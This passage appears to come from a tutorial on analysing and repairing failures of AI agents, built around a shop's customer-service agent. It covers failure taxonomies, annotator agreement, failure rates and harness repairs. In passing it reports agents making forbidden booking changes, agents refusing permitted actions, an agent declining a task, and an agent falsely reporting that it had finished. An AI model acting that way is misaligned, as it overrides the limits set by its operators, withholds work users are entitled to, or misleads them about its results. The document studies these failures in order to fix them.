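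Outside services can also respond differently during a replay, though the shop largely avoids this by using local copies of its tools. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error instead of the page it had returned in the original run. Replaying the recorded start of a run still reproduced the same failure more often than restarting completely (80.8% of reruns compared with 68.0%), and the advantage was largest when the replayed part was long.

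Runs with irreversible actions need a test environment, because each rerun of the toaster trial might otherwise send real money to a customer. The team must also restore the conversation and the database to the same moment, or the toaster refund would already be in the database when a rerun from step 4 begins.

The shop has to save this state during the original trial. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs for their reruns because the messages alone didn't contain enough information to restart the agents. They had to collect new failures, and adding a way to save and restore states took considerable engineering.

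This method can also require many reruns. In the shop's example, testing one step takes 20 reruns, so testing three suspected steps in each of the 150 failures would take 9,000, or 18 times as many runs as the original evaluation. The team could instead choose ten of the 60 "find order" failures, from different tasks, and test one step in each. With those 200 reruns, it could find out whether the mistake it plans to repair causes those trials to fail.

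## Sorting failures into classes and counting their rates

The shop's team knows the stage at which each of its 150 failures began. Sorting them by type of mistake lets the team count the same mistakes in later versions of the agent. Several published schemes for classifying agent failures use grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list.

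### From notes to classes

The team already has a note that plainly describes the mistake in each failed trace. Writing such notes before choosing any categories is called open coding. The next step is axial coding, in which the reader groups similar notes and names each group. Six invented notes from the shop show how this works.

| | Note on the trace | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asked about a kettle, agent noted the toaster's order number | Wrong order |
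| 2 | Customer asked when a lamp would arrive, agent gave the date for a rug in another order | Wrong order |
| 3 | Agent refused a kettle refund as too late, using the toaster's purchase date | Wrong order |
| 4 | Agent refused a mug refund as too late, counting from the order date instead of the delivery date | Miscounted return period |
| 5 | Agent refunded a kettle but not its delivery charge | Wrong amount |
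| 6 | Agent refunded the full price after the customer had accepted half | Wrong amount |

The agent wrongly refused a refund in both notes 3 and 4, but for different reasons. In note 3 it read the wrong order, and in note 4 it miscounted the days. Grouping the notes by what the customer saw would put these two together, even though showing item names more clearly beside the order numbers might prevent the mistake in note 3 but wouldn't help with the one in note 4. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes written rules for such decisions. The researchers merged labels that referred to the same mechanism and split similar-looking failures that differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering.

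Notes 5 and 6 are harder to classify. In note 5 the agent may lack the information that the shop refunds delivery charges, while in note 6 it seems to have lost track of an agreement. These problems would need different fixes, but with only one example of each, the team can keep them in one class for now and split it if more traces confirm the difference.

The team then writes an inclusion rule for each class, freezes the definitions and relabels every failure, including those it read first. Otherwise, the early failures would keep labels chosen before the later classes existed. Barke and colleagues followed this procedure for the scheme in AgentRx. They then labelled 45 traces from two other datasets with the frozen definitions, to check that the categories also fitted agents whose traces had not been used to design them.

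Some evidence supports writing notes before choosing labels. *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) reports an experiment by Atla, a company that sells evaluation tools. Annotators marked the errors in about 50 failed customer-service traces, and Atla measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed closely on where the errors were (0.865) but hardly at all on the type of error when they had to choose from a fixed list (0.094). When they wrote free comments that Atla classified afterwards, agreement on the type was 0.759. Atla doesn't explain who or what classified the comments, and using a single classifier would remove some disagreement by itself. Still, the annotators seem to have seen similar mistakes and differed mainly over what to call them.

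### What makes a class usable

The shop might classify a trial as "wrong order" if the lookup result lists the order the customer meant but the agent selects, checks or changes a different one. This rule excludes trials in which the tool returns faulty records or the customer's description fits two orders equally well.

A reader can check every part of this rule against the trace. A class called "the agent was confused" would leave each reader to guess which runs belong in it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its ten classes as a condition on the steps of a run. For example, an "action mismatch" occurs when an action does not fit the purpose stated in the step before it. A language model still has to judge whether the two fit, so a precise rule reduces the room for interpretation but does not remove it.

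Each failed trial gets one label, for the mistake at its decisive step, so the class counts add up to 150. Jarmak recommends counting only one label per case, even when a reader adds other tags to describe it. Some failed trials have two independent mistakes and no decisive step. The shop can label these by the first mistake the agent never corrected and record the other as a tag.

Classifying failures by how their traces end would hide the causes. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on web page controls such as sliders and date pickers. Of the failed traces analysed, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating an action. These loops occurred in roughly 48 to 67% of traces in every category of failure, so a class for loops would mix unrelated mistakes. In one run, the agent had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that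 the column was already correct, and spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished.

A class should also be narrow enough to suggest a repair. In AgentRx's scheme, most of the shop's wrong orders would count as "misinterpretation of tool output", along with cases where an agent misreads a price or a date. That label is useful for comparing very different agents, but it is too broad for the shop to know what to change. A class for "refunds the toaster instead of the kettle" would be too narrow, because it would contain only one task.

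### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar originally advised reading at least 100 traces and stopping when new ones no longer revealed new classes or changed existing ones, a point researchers call saturation. Jarmak calls the figure of 100 "an unmeasured protocol choice", since no study has tested it. In a September 2026 revision, Husain and Shankar recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces, then have an AI agent search a pool of roughly 100 for similar failures. The person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

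"Stop when nothing new appears" is a vague rule, because a run of familiar failures can happen by chance. If 10% of failures belonged to classes the team had not yet seen, the team would still have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of reading 20 failures in a row without finding a new class.

A better guide is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of classes seen exactly once. If *f*₁ classes contain a single failure each and the team has read *n* failures, then

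chance that the next failure belongs to a new class ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Suppose the shop has read 100 of its 150 failures, and three classes have only one failure each. The next failure then has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new class. If many classes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all.

A 3% chance that each further failure belongs to a new class may be low enough to stop looking for common classes, but the list may still be incomplete. At that rate, the remaining 50 failures have about a 78% chance of including at least one from a new class (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The team should read them if an unseen class might be serious, such as sending one customer's details to another.

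The estimate is also noisy, because a slightly different sample of failures could easily have given a count of one or six instead of three. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the estimate to repeated runs of a clustering algorithm, warns that a stopping rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early when the sample is small.

Repeated trials of the same task also aren't independent, whereas the estimate, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out, assumes independent draws from one distribution. If an unusual task fails the same way in all five trials, its class contains five failures and doesn't count towards *f*₁, even though the team has seen it in only one task. The shop should therefore count tasks instead of trials. If its 100 failures came from 40 tasks, and six classes each appeared in only one task, the chance that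 the next failing task belongs to a new class would be about 6/40, or 15%.

Finding new failure classes and measuring their rates require different samples. Traces that an AI agent picks because they resemble known failures are not a random sample, so counting classes in them would overstate how common those failures are. Jarmak also notes that about 100 traces are too few to estimate a rare class's rate precisely. The shop avoids the selection problem by labelling all 150 failures.

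### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two support managers label the same failures differently, the class counts depend on who did the labelling. As with the model grader, raw agreement can look high simply because a class is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person used each label just as often but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

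In this invented example, two managers each review 100 failures and decide whether each one belongs to a class. The numbers for the rare class match those in an example from Jarmak.

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 35 | 10 | 55 | 90% | 52% | 0.79 |
| A rare class | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

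The managers agree on 90% of failures in both rows. But they agreed on only five of the 15 failures that at least one of them put in the rare class. Most of their agreement came from the 85 failures that obviously belonged in other classes. The team should therefore calculate kappa for each class as well as for the whole scheme. If both managers gave every failure the same label, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

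Kappa measures how consistently annotators label traces, and annotators who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Kappa also depends on which traces they label. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 of 800 runs by research agents and revised the categories until they agreed. This is a good way to sharpen definitions, but the final agreement partly reflects their discussion of those 50 runs. Annotators need to label new traces separately to test whether the definitions work without discussion.

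Published kappas often come from small samples. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators, with three people labeling 30 traces. If chance agreement was about 20%, as the mix of categories suggests, each pair disagreed on two or three traces, and one more disagreement would have lowered that pair's kappa by about 0.04.

### Published schemes and why their frequencies do not transfer

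The best-known scheme is MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study 150 traces and derived 14 classes in three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task specification or repeats a step
- **Coordination between agents:** for example, one agent ignores another's input or withholds information
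- **Verification:** for example, an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result

Three annotators labelled 15 traces and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then labelled more than 1,600 traces, mostly with a language model whose labels matched those of human experts with a kappa of 0.77. The mix of failures differed between agent systems.

AgentRx has nine categories and applies to single agents as well as groups. The table gives each category's share of failed runs in the three domains that Barke and colleagues used to develop the scheme.

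| Category | Meaning | Customer service | Cloud incidents | Web and file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | Ignores directions or departs from the agreed plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Invention of information | Adds, changes or omits facts without support | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Invalid invocation | Calls a tool with missing or malformed inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Draws a wrong conclusion from a tool's result | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
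| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstands the goal and makes the wrong plan | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Under-specified intent | Lacks information it needs at that point | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | Has no tool for the requested action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Guardrails triggered | Meets a safety block or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| System failure | Cannot connect to a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
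| Failed runs | | 39 | 42 | 44 |

Under-specified intent is the largest category in customer service, with 13 of 39 failures, but it accounts for none of the 44 failures on web and file tasks. The samples are small, but the 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap (21% to 49% and 0% to 8%). This is probably because customers often give details only when an agent asks, while the web tasks are questions that already contain most of what the agent needs. Access restrictions show the opposite pattern, since an agent browsing the open web can meet blocked pages and a customer-service agent using a few local tools cannot. If the shop planned its repairs around the web column, it would prepare for blocked pages that its agent never meets and overlook missing information.

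Some failure classes cannot occur in certain systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several MAST classes require communication between agents, so a comparison of failure profiles must account for how much the agents communicate. The shop's single agent, for example, can never ignore another agent's input. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies systems in which each agent keeps its own private records. Three MAST classes don't arise in these systems because they assume a shared process, and some of the failures that do occur have no equivalent in MAST. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a label that MAST lacks.

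The boundaries between classes are also partly a matter of choice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and reduced them to six. It describes the overlap between independent schemes as encouraging but acknowledges that another team might group the failures differently.

A class that is common among failures may not explain them, because it may also be common among successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful traces as well as failed ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an agent wrongly approved a result in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably blame this behaviour for almost all of them. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%.

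A published scheme is most useful to the shop as a checklist after the team has written its own notes. If the scheme contains a class the team never used, the team can check whether its agent avoids that mistake, never has the chance to make it, or makes it unnoticed.

### Letting a model find the classes

Language models can also write the notes and form the classes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that builds a new scheme from each agent's traces. It identifies the subject matter and the agents' roles, proposes classes, removes duplicates and discards classes that the traces don't support. Four language models then label five new traces independently and discuss their differences. If their average kappa for broad areas of failure is below 0.75, the system revises the classes and tries again, for up to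 five rounds.

This test shows whether models can apply the classes consistently, but not whether the classes are correct, as the AdaMAST paper acknowledges. The paper therefore compares the results with labels from four human experts on 117 traces. With the same models and prompts, AdaMAST's classes gave a kappa of 0.682 against the experts, compared with 0.516 for the 20 categories that came with the traces. Both figures measure agreement on broad areas, so they don't show that AdaMAST separated specific mistakes as a person would.

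On average, any two of the schemes for six different domains shared only 14% of the classes found in either one. Some of the difference may come from wording, since models can give different names to the same failure. Mapping the classes onto general types, such as looping or running out of context, raised the overlap to 50%.

It is less clear that custom classes help an agent more than a fixed list. In one test, a coding agent reviewed its own work against a list of failures before submitting it. It solved 34 of 50 tasks with MAST's fixed list of 14 classes, 35 with AdaMAST's custom classes, and 30 when it reflected on its work without a list.

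Automatic methods also miss some classes that people find. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares an automatic scheme with schemes that experts built after reading about 500 traces from each of three benchmarks. The automatic scheme covered at least 70% of the experts' classes on every benchmark and 90.9% on the best, and it included some classes that the experts had not listed.

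Assigning failures to existing classes is error-prone too. In customer service, a version of AgentRx chose the right category for 47% of failures. In three runs, it never correctly identified under-specified intent, the most common category. A team that relied on these counts could overlook the main reason its agent failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models also disagreed on detailed failure labels, even when they received identical inputs and definitions.

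The method for grouping notes affects how useful the classes are. Atla compared two methods. In the first, a model read a large batch of notes and proposed patterns. In the second, software converted the notes into lists of numbers that represented their meaning and grouped similar ones, and a model described each group. A model judge rated 87.5% of the patterns from the second method as specific, compared with 54.7% from the first. For example, the first method proposed the vague pattern "inappropriate handoffs", while the second found a separate class for handoffs to an agent that didn't exist. The notes still needed checking, because people agreed with only 64.3% of the model's criticisms.

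Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, recommends building the classification scheme from human review instead of asking a model to invent it. The tool he describes updates the classes while a person annotates, and searches earlier traces whenever a new pattern appears. This division of work fits the evidence that models can quickly search for a known mistake but may overlook or mislabel an important class. The shop's team has already read its 150 failures by hand, so a model would save the most time on later versions of the agent, once the team has measured the model's errors for each class.

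Changing the scheme also makes counts harder to compare over time. AdaMAST revises its classes as an agent changes, and in one long run the list shrank from 36 classes to 16. A class can then disappear because the system merged it with another, even though the agent still makes the mistake. The shop should number each version of its scheme, as with the task set, and relabel old failures before comparing them with new ones. It should also keep an "other" class, because growth in that class suggests that the scheme no longer fits the agent.

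### Two labellings with different results

ComponentBench shows how much the apparent mix of failures can depend on the labelling method. Guan and colleagues used fixed rules to label 8,864 failed traces from five models, based on evidence such as whether the agent had dragged anything or typed a value. Separately, a language model read 2,752 failed runs by one of the five models.

| Failure class | Fixed rules | Language model |
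|---|---|---|
| Wrong target or wrong copy of a control | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing the procedure for a particular control | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Missing a final confirmation | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Losing an open menu or selection | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Moving a slider or similar control to the wrong value | 20.2% | No such class |
| Repeating actions without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Failed drag | 4.3% | No such class |
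| Wrong value for the request | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The largest class was setting a control to the wrong value when the rules sorted the failures, but choosing the wrong target when the language model sorted them. A developer who started with the largest class would therefore work on a different problem depending on the method.

Guan and colleagues warn that the percentages are not directly comparable, because the two sets of failures overlap but are not the same. The language model also had no separate classes for wrong slider values or failed drags, so it had to put those failures in other classes. Applying both methods to the same traces, with one list of classes, would show how much of the difference comes from the labelling.

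Individual labels were uncertain too. Guan and colleagues wrote detailed explanations of 20 failures and asked a second language model to challenge each one using the original evidence. This review changed five of the labels. In one of the five, an agent that seemed to be adjusting a value imprecisely had been moving it steadily in the wrong direction.

### Three rates for one class

After relabelling, the shop finds that all 60 failures at the "find order" stage belong to the "wrong order" class. If a model had assigned the labels, the team would have to correct this count for the model's errors before using it. The team can divide the count by three different totals.

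| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 60/150 = 40% | How much of what goes wrong is this mistake? |
| Share of trials | 60/500 = 12% | How many trials on this set does the mistake spoil? |
| Share of exposed trials | 60/200 = 30% | How often does the agent choose wrongly when it could? |

An exposed trial is one in which the failure could have occurred. For "wrong order", a trial is exposed if the customer has more than one order, which is the case in 40 of the 100 tasks, or 200 of the 500 trials.

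The share of failures helps a team describe its current problems, but it can change even if the agent handles orders the same way. The following invented cases start from the shop's current results and change one thing at a time. They assume that a trial passes once the team fixes the mistake that made it fail.

| Case | All failures | Wrong orders | Share of failures | Share of trials | Share of exposed trials |
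|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present results | 150 | 60 | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| Team fixes 30 return-period failures | 120 | 60 | 50% | 12% | 30% |
| New fault causes 90 other failures | 240 | 60 | 25% | 12% | 30% |
| Team replaces half the tasks with several orders | 120 | 30 | 25% | 6% | 30% |
| Agent confuses orders half as often | 120 | 30 | 25% | 6% | 15% |

Fixing the return-period failures raises the share of failures that are wrong orders from 40% to 50%, although the agent makes as many of these mistakes as before. A new fault elsewhere lowers the share to 25%, which could look like progress. The shares add up to 100%, so when one falls, at least one other must rise.

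The share of trials avoids this problem as long as the tasks stay the same. But replacing half of the tasks that involve several orders gives the same 6% as a real improvement in the agent. Only the rate among exposed trials differs between these two cases, so it is the best of the three for comparing the agent's behaviour on different sets of tasks.

The shop can also use the exposed rate to predict what share of its conversations the error will affect. If customers with several orders account for 5% of real conversations, a 30% error rate would affect 1.5% of all conversations, or 15% if they account for half. The prediction is reliable only if the test tasks are as difficult as ordinary requests, which is doubtful for tasks based on complaints.

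Published tables often report only each class's share of failures. In AgentRx's customer-service data, 13 failures, or 33.3% of the total, had under-specified intent. Barke and colleagues ran 115 tasks once each, so those 13 failures were about 11% of trials. Calculating the rate among exposed trials, those in which the agent had to ask for missing information, would also require the number of such trials.

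The team should define exposure using facts about the task that are fixed before the trial begins. Suppose it counted only trials in which the agent had retrieved several orders. If 4 of the 200 trials had already failed because the agent couldn't identify the customer, the rate would be 60/196, or 30.6%. That is a fair measure of how well the agent chooses between orders it has seen, but the denominator depends on what the agent does. A new version that gave up early on difficult customers could remove its hardest cases from the count and appear better at choosing orders.

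Even when the task defines exposure, fixing one class of failure can raise the count of another, because trials that used to fail early now get further. If the agent learned to identify those four customers, it would have four more chances to pick the wrong order.

The exposed rate is less certain than the pass rate because it is based on fewer trials. With 40 tasks, five trials per task and a correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same task, the 95% margin around a rate of 30% is about 11 percentage points. For a rarer situation, the rate may be based on too few cases to be reliable. If the agent fails in five of ten trials where a customer accepts a partial refund, the rate is 50%, but all ten trials may come from two tasks. Reporting the result as 5 of 10 trials on two tasks shows how limited the evidence is, and the team can write more tasks of that kind before it decides which class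 to repair.

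## Repairing a failure class compared with patching a single case

The shop's team has counted its failures by class and must now decide what to change. It could patch the case behind the complaint, for instance by adding a line to the prompt about customers who have ordered both a kettle and a toaster. Or it could look for a change that prevents wrong orders in general. The argument for the general repair has four premises:

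1. A few classes contain most of the failures.
2. The failures in a class share a cause.
3. A change to that cause also prevents failures of the same class that nobody has seen yet.
4. Every change has a cost, because it adds instructions or code and may break something that worked.

If all four conditions hold, one general repair prevents more failures than one patch and takes less work than dozens of patches. A team can design a general repair after a single complaint if it finds the right cause. By sorting failures into classes, the team learns how common the cause is and gets tasks for testing the repair.

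### What each repair would gain the shop

The kettle task accounts for 5 of the 500 trials. Even if the agent had failed all five and the patch fixed them all, passes would rise only from 350 to 355, or from 70% to 71%. Wrong orders cause 60 trials to fail, across as many as 40 tasks. Patching those tasks one at a time could take 40 patches, and the next customer might have a problem with a lamp, which none of the patches covers.

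Suppose the team instead adds code to the harness that checks, before any tool call that uses an order number, whether that order contains the item the customer named. In this invented example, wrong orders fall from 60 to 12. The check can still miss a case where the agent reads the toaster's purchase date and refuses the refund, because the agent may not make another tool call.

The other 48 trials used to fail before they reached the later stages, and some will now fail there, so adding all 48 to the 350 passes, for a total of 398 or 79.6%, would overstate the result. In the original test, 350 of the 430 trials that found the right order passed, or 81.4%. At that rate, about 39 of the 48 will pass, which gives 389 passes, or 77.8%. If all 48 were refund requests, which fail more often at the later stages, only about 36 would pass, and the overall pass rate would be 77.1%.

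The repair would also make the later stages look worse. About 4 of the 9 new failures would occur at the policy check, raising that stage's failure count from 36 to 40, but the share of trials that pass the stage would stay at 91.6%.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports such masked failures appearing in a benchmark of medical records. A tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often acted on the incomplete data. After changes that included telling the agent how many records remained, failures to find information fell from 10 to 0 on 30 tasks. But the agents now read more data, and on four tasks they reached their limit on text or steps, which had not happened before. Total failures fell from 11 to 5.

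### Whether the failures in a class share a cause

Failures tend to repeat. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks in which an agent added lessons to a written playbook as it went. Of its 142 failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five. The researchers counted two failures as similar if software rated their similarity above 0.8, so failures that looked alike may not have had the same cause.

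Some failures may be limited to one task. Huang and colleagues tested explanations of failures on sibling tasks, and they label a failure "task-specific" if the error recurs in none of those tasks. A general repair for such a failure would help little more than a patch would.

Failures also seem more concentrated when the team defines its classes more broadly, so merging classes doesn't strengthen the case for a general repair.

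The clearest cases of failures sharing a cause involve faults outside the model. *Taxi* (2026), which presents a system for grouping the steps of agent runs, describes five cases from production. In one, a revoked access token caused almost identical login failures across many unrelated runs. In another, a search tool silently mishandled certain patterns and returned no matches. Someone reading one of these runs might have taught the agent to search differently, but repairing the tool would help every run that used it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a class of failures has a single cause.

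The failures in a class may also share only a symptom. *Self-Harness* (2026) points out that two runs can both end in a timeout and still need different changes to the harness. It therefore groups failures only if the grader rejected the same thing, the agent's behaviour contributed in the same way, and the same mechanism was involved.

Song and colleagues found that even a class defined by the agent's mistake can need more than one repair. In airline tasks, some agents made forbidden booking changes, while others refused to make permitted ones. A check in the booking tool can reject a forbidden change, but it can't help an agent that never attempts a permitted one. For those cases, the researchers made the lookup tool show whether each booking could be changed.

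Before building a full repair, the shop can try a rough version on ten wrong-order failures from different tasks, and rerun the same tasks with the unchanged agent for comparison. If the change helps in only half the tasks, the class probably has more than one cause, and the team should consider splitting it.

### HarnessFix and recurring flaws

Chen and colleagues, whose diagnostic system HarnessFix links the steps of a trace, use it to repair agents as well. They argue that a single failed run can be accidental, so HarnessFix merges diagnoses before it changes anything. Language models carry out the process in four steps:

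1. **Diagnose:** For each failed run, HarnessFix records the responsible steps, the evidence and the part of the harness involved, such as tools, memory or control flow.
2. **Merge:** It compares diagnoses that involve the same part of the harness and combines those with the same root cause into one record of a recurring flaw.
3. **Repair:** It chooses from a list of repair types, drawn from the development history of 30 open-source agents. It then specifies which files the repair may change and what the harness must do afterwards.
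4. **Test:** It runs the changed harness on separate validation tasks, and keeps the change only if the flaw becomes less common and few tasks regress.

For the AppWorld run that ended without creating a payment request, the repair made the harness require evidence of a change in the app before accepting the task as complete. That rule can catch the same mistake in tasks that don't involve payments.

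Chen and colleagues measured the results on test tasks kept out of the repair process. They also removed parts of HarnessFix to see how much each contributed. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs.

| Version | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3 | 45.3 | 36.7 | 17.6 |
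| Full HarnessFix | 61.7 | 57.3 | 43.0 | 26.5 |
| Changes to prompts only | 50.6 | 48.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| No list of repair types | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| No diagnosis from traces | 51.1 | 50.7 | 38.1 | 21.6 |
| No regression test before acceptance | 55.6 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 24.5 |
| Number of test tasks | 60 | 100 | 90 | 34 |

The full HarnessFix system gained 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, the gain amounted to about three tasks. When HarnessFix could change only prompts, its average gain fell from 11.4 points to 3.0, so most of the improvement depended on changes to other parts of the harness.

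None of these experiments isolates the merging step. The version without diagnosis omitted both the search for responsible steps and the merging, and either omission could explain its lower scores. A direct test would keep the diagnoses but repair each failure separately. The closest comparison is in *Trace2Skill* (2026), which presents a method for turning traces into written instructions. On spreadsheet tasks, it compares combining the lessons from many traces at once with editing the instructions after every trace or small batch. *Trace2Skill* describes the advantage of combining them as greater speed with no loss of quality, so merging may save work without producing better instructions.

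The repairs were also partly specific to the model. Chen and colleagues repaired a GAIA harness based on GPT-5 mini's failures, then used it with four other models, whose scores rose by 5.5 to 9.5 points. Running HarnessFix separately for each of those models raised their scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points.

### Aegis and changes to the environment

Song and colleagues changed the agent's tools without changing the agent or its model. They studied 142 failed runs from five benchmarks and designed changes for five of their six failure classes.

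| Failure class | Change to the tools |
|---|---|
| Fails to find the information it needs | Show what else is available nearby |
| Loses track of where it is | State the current folder after every move |
| Misuses the data a tool returns | Return sorted lists or totals with the data |
| Breaks a rule or refuses a permitted action | Reject forbidden actions and label permitted ones |
| Runs out of text or steps | Run the likely next call and return both results |
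| Ignores an instruction from the user | None |

Success rates rose by an average of 11.8 points on the tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0 points on tasks they had not. The changes therefore prevented some failures the researchers had not seen, but the gain on the unstudied tasks was about 40% smaller.

On the studied tasks with GPT-4.1, some failure counts fell by a total of 32, while others rose by a total of 11. Failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11, though no change had targeted them. Song and colleagues attribute such increases to later failures that earlier ones had hidden. Side effects of the changes and ordinary variation between runs could also have contributed.

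Neither HarnessFix nor Aegis compares class repairs with single-case patches made from the same failures and with the same effort. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives indirect evidence against single-case patches. Most of the automatic edits it examined were memorised fixes for particular tasks. These edits saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but rarely turned a failure into a pass.

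### Failures that return and fixes that outlast them

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) follows a set of personal files on job applications, language study and deadlines that three AI agent tools edited daily for six weeks. Its ledger contains 118 failures. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, in most cases because fewer than seven days had passed since the fix.

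Of the 47 cases with a known outcome, 83% recurred, but this probably overstates the true rate. A recurrence counted immediately, while a fix counted as a success only after at least seven days without a recurrence. The categories were also broad, so a "recurrence" could be a different mistake of the same general kind.

A fix can work on a narrow class of failures while the wider problem continues. For example, out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the failures, 35 of them found on a single day of audits. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that had to change together, then one for incorrect counts, then one for references to renamed scripts. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but a different form of outdated text appeared within one to nine days. None of the checks removed the underlying cause, which was that the documents described files that kept changing.

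Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures in copies of the files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times with the fix for that failure and three times without it. The table shows how often each failure occurred.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that someone had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
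| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleting unsaved work with a reset command | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

In three of the four completed replays, the failure did not occur even without its fix. A newer model may no longer make these mistakes, or the replay may have lacked whatever triggered them. Three clean runs are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The dash and reset replays also don't show that the fixes are unnecessary, because a written ban on the dash remained in both conditions and no run attempted the reset command.

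The code checks worked when there was an error to catch. The check on counts blocked the agent's first attempt to save its work and listed the incorrect lines, which the agent then corrected. In a replay with the older Sonnet 5, another check caught a forbidden dash. By contrast, a written rule about time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which gave inflated estimates in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a study by Sharma in which turning written instructions into code checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

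All of the ledger's evidence comes from the files of one person, who wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay. With three runs per condition, even the clearest result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 2, has a one-sided *p* of 0.10. But the replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computing, so a team could repeat this kind of test whenever it changes models.

### The cost of accumulated fixes

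Written fixes are easy to add and hard to remove. Many coding agents start work by reading a file of standing instructions, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked these files in 1,867 code repositories. The number of instructions grew by an average of 226% over a file's lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions. About two thirds of the removed instructions were lost in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file. After their first such rewrite, files grew faster.

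Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction and can't safely test whether it is still needed. If two instructions prevent the same failure, removing either one seems harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. A complete test would have to try every combination of instructions, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion. If each instruction had a note explaining its purpose, a maintainer could test that purpose directly.

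In a simulation, Chakrabarti had language models maintain a set of instructions by responding to failures over 51 rounds. Without notes, the set ended up 211% larger than a reference set. With notes that only the maintainer could read, it was 1.4% larger, and the agent met the same share of its requirements (44%). The shop could attach a similar note to its order check, recording the failure class, the model in use and the tasks that test it.

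Not every instruction file keeps growing. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which most rule files for Cursor, a coding assistant, never changed after being added. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), one team's list of behavioural rules grew from 5 to 18 in three weeks and then stayed at 18 for a week, which is too short to show that growth had stopped.

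Researchers also disagree about whether the length of an instruction file itself does harm. Chakrabarti cites studies in which models followed instructions less well as the number of instructions grew. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a 1,650-session experiment by McMillan that found no significant effect of file length. Conflicting instructions do sometimes cause trouble. In *HarnessX* (2026), adding a sixth reminder to a telecom agent's instructions reduced its compliance from 94.7% to 80.7%.

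Changing an agent's capabilities seems to cause fewer regressions than changing its instructions. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares automatic patches of both kinds. Both kinds fixed a similar share of failing tasks, but the share of previously passing tasks that failed afterwards was 9 percentage points lower with the capability patches.

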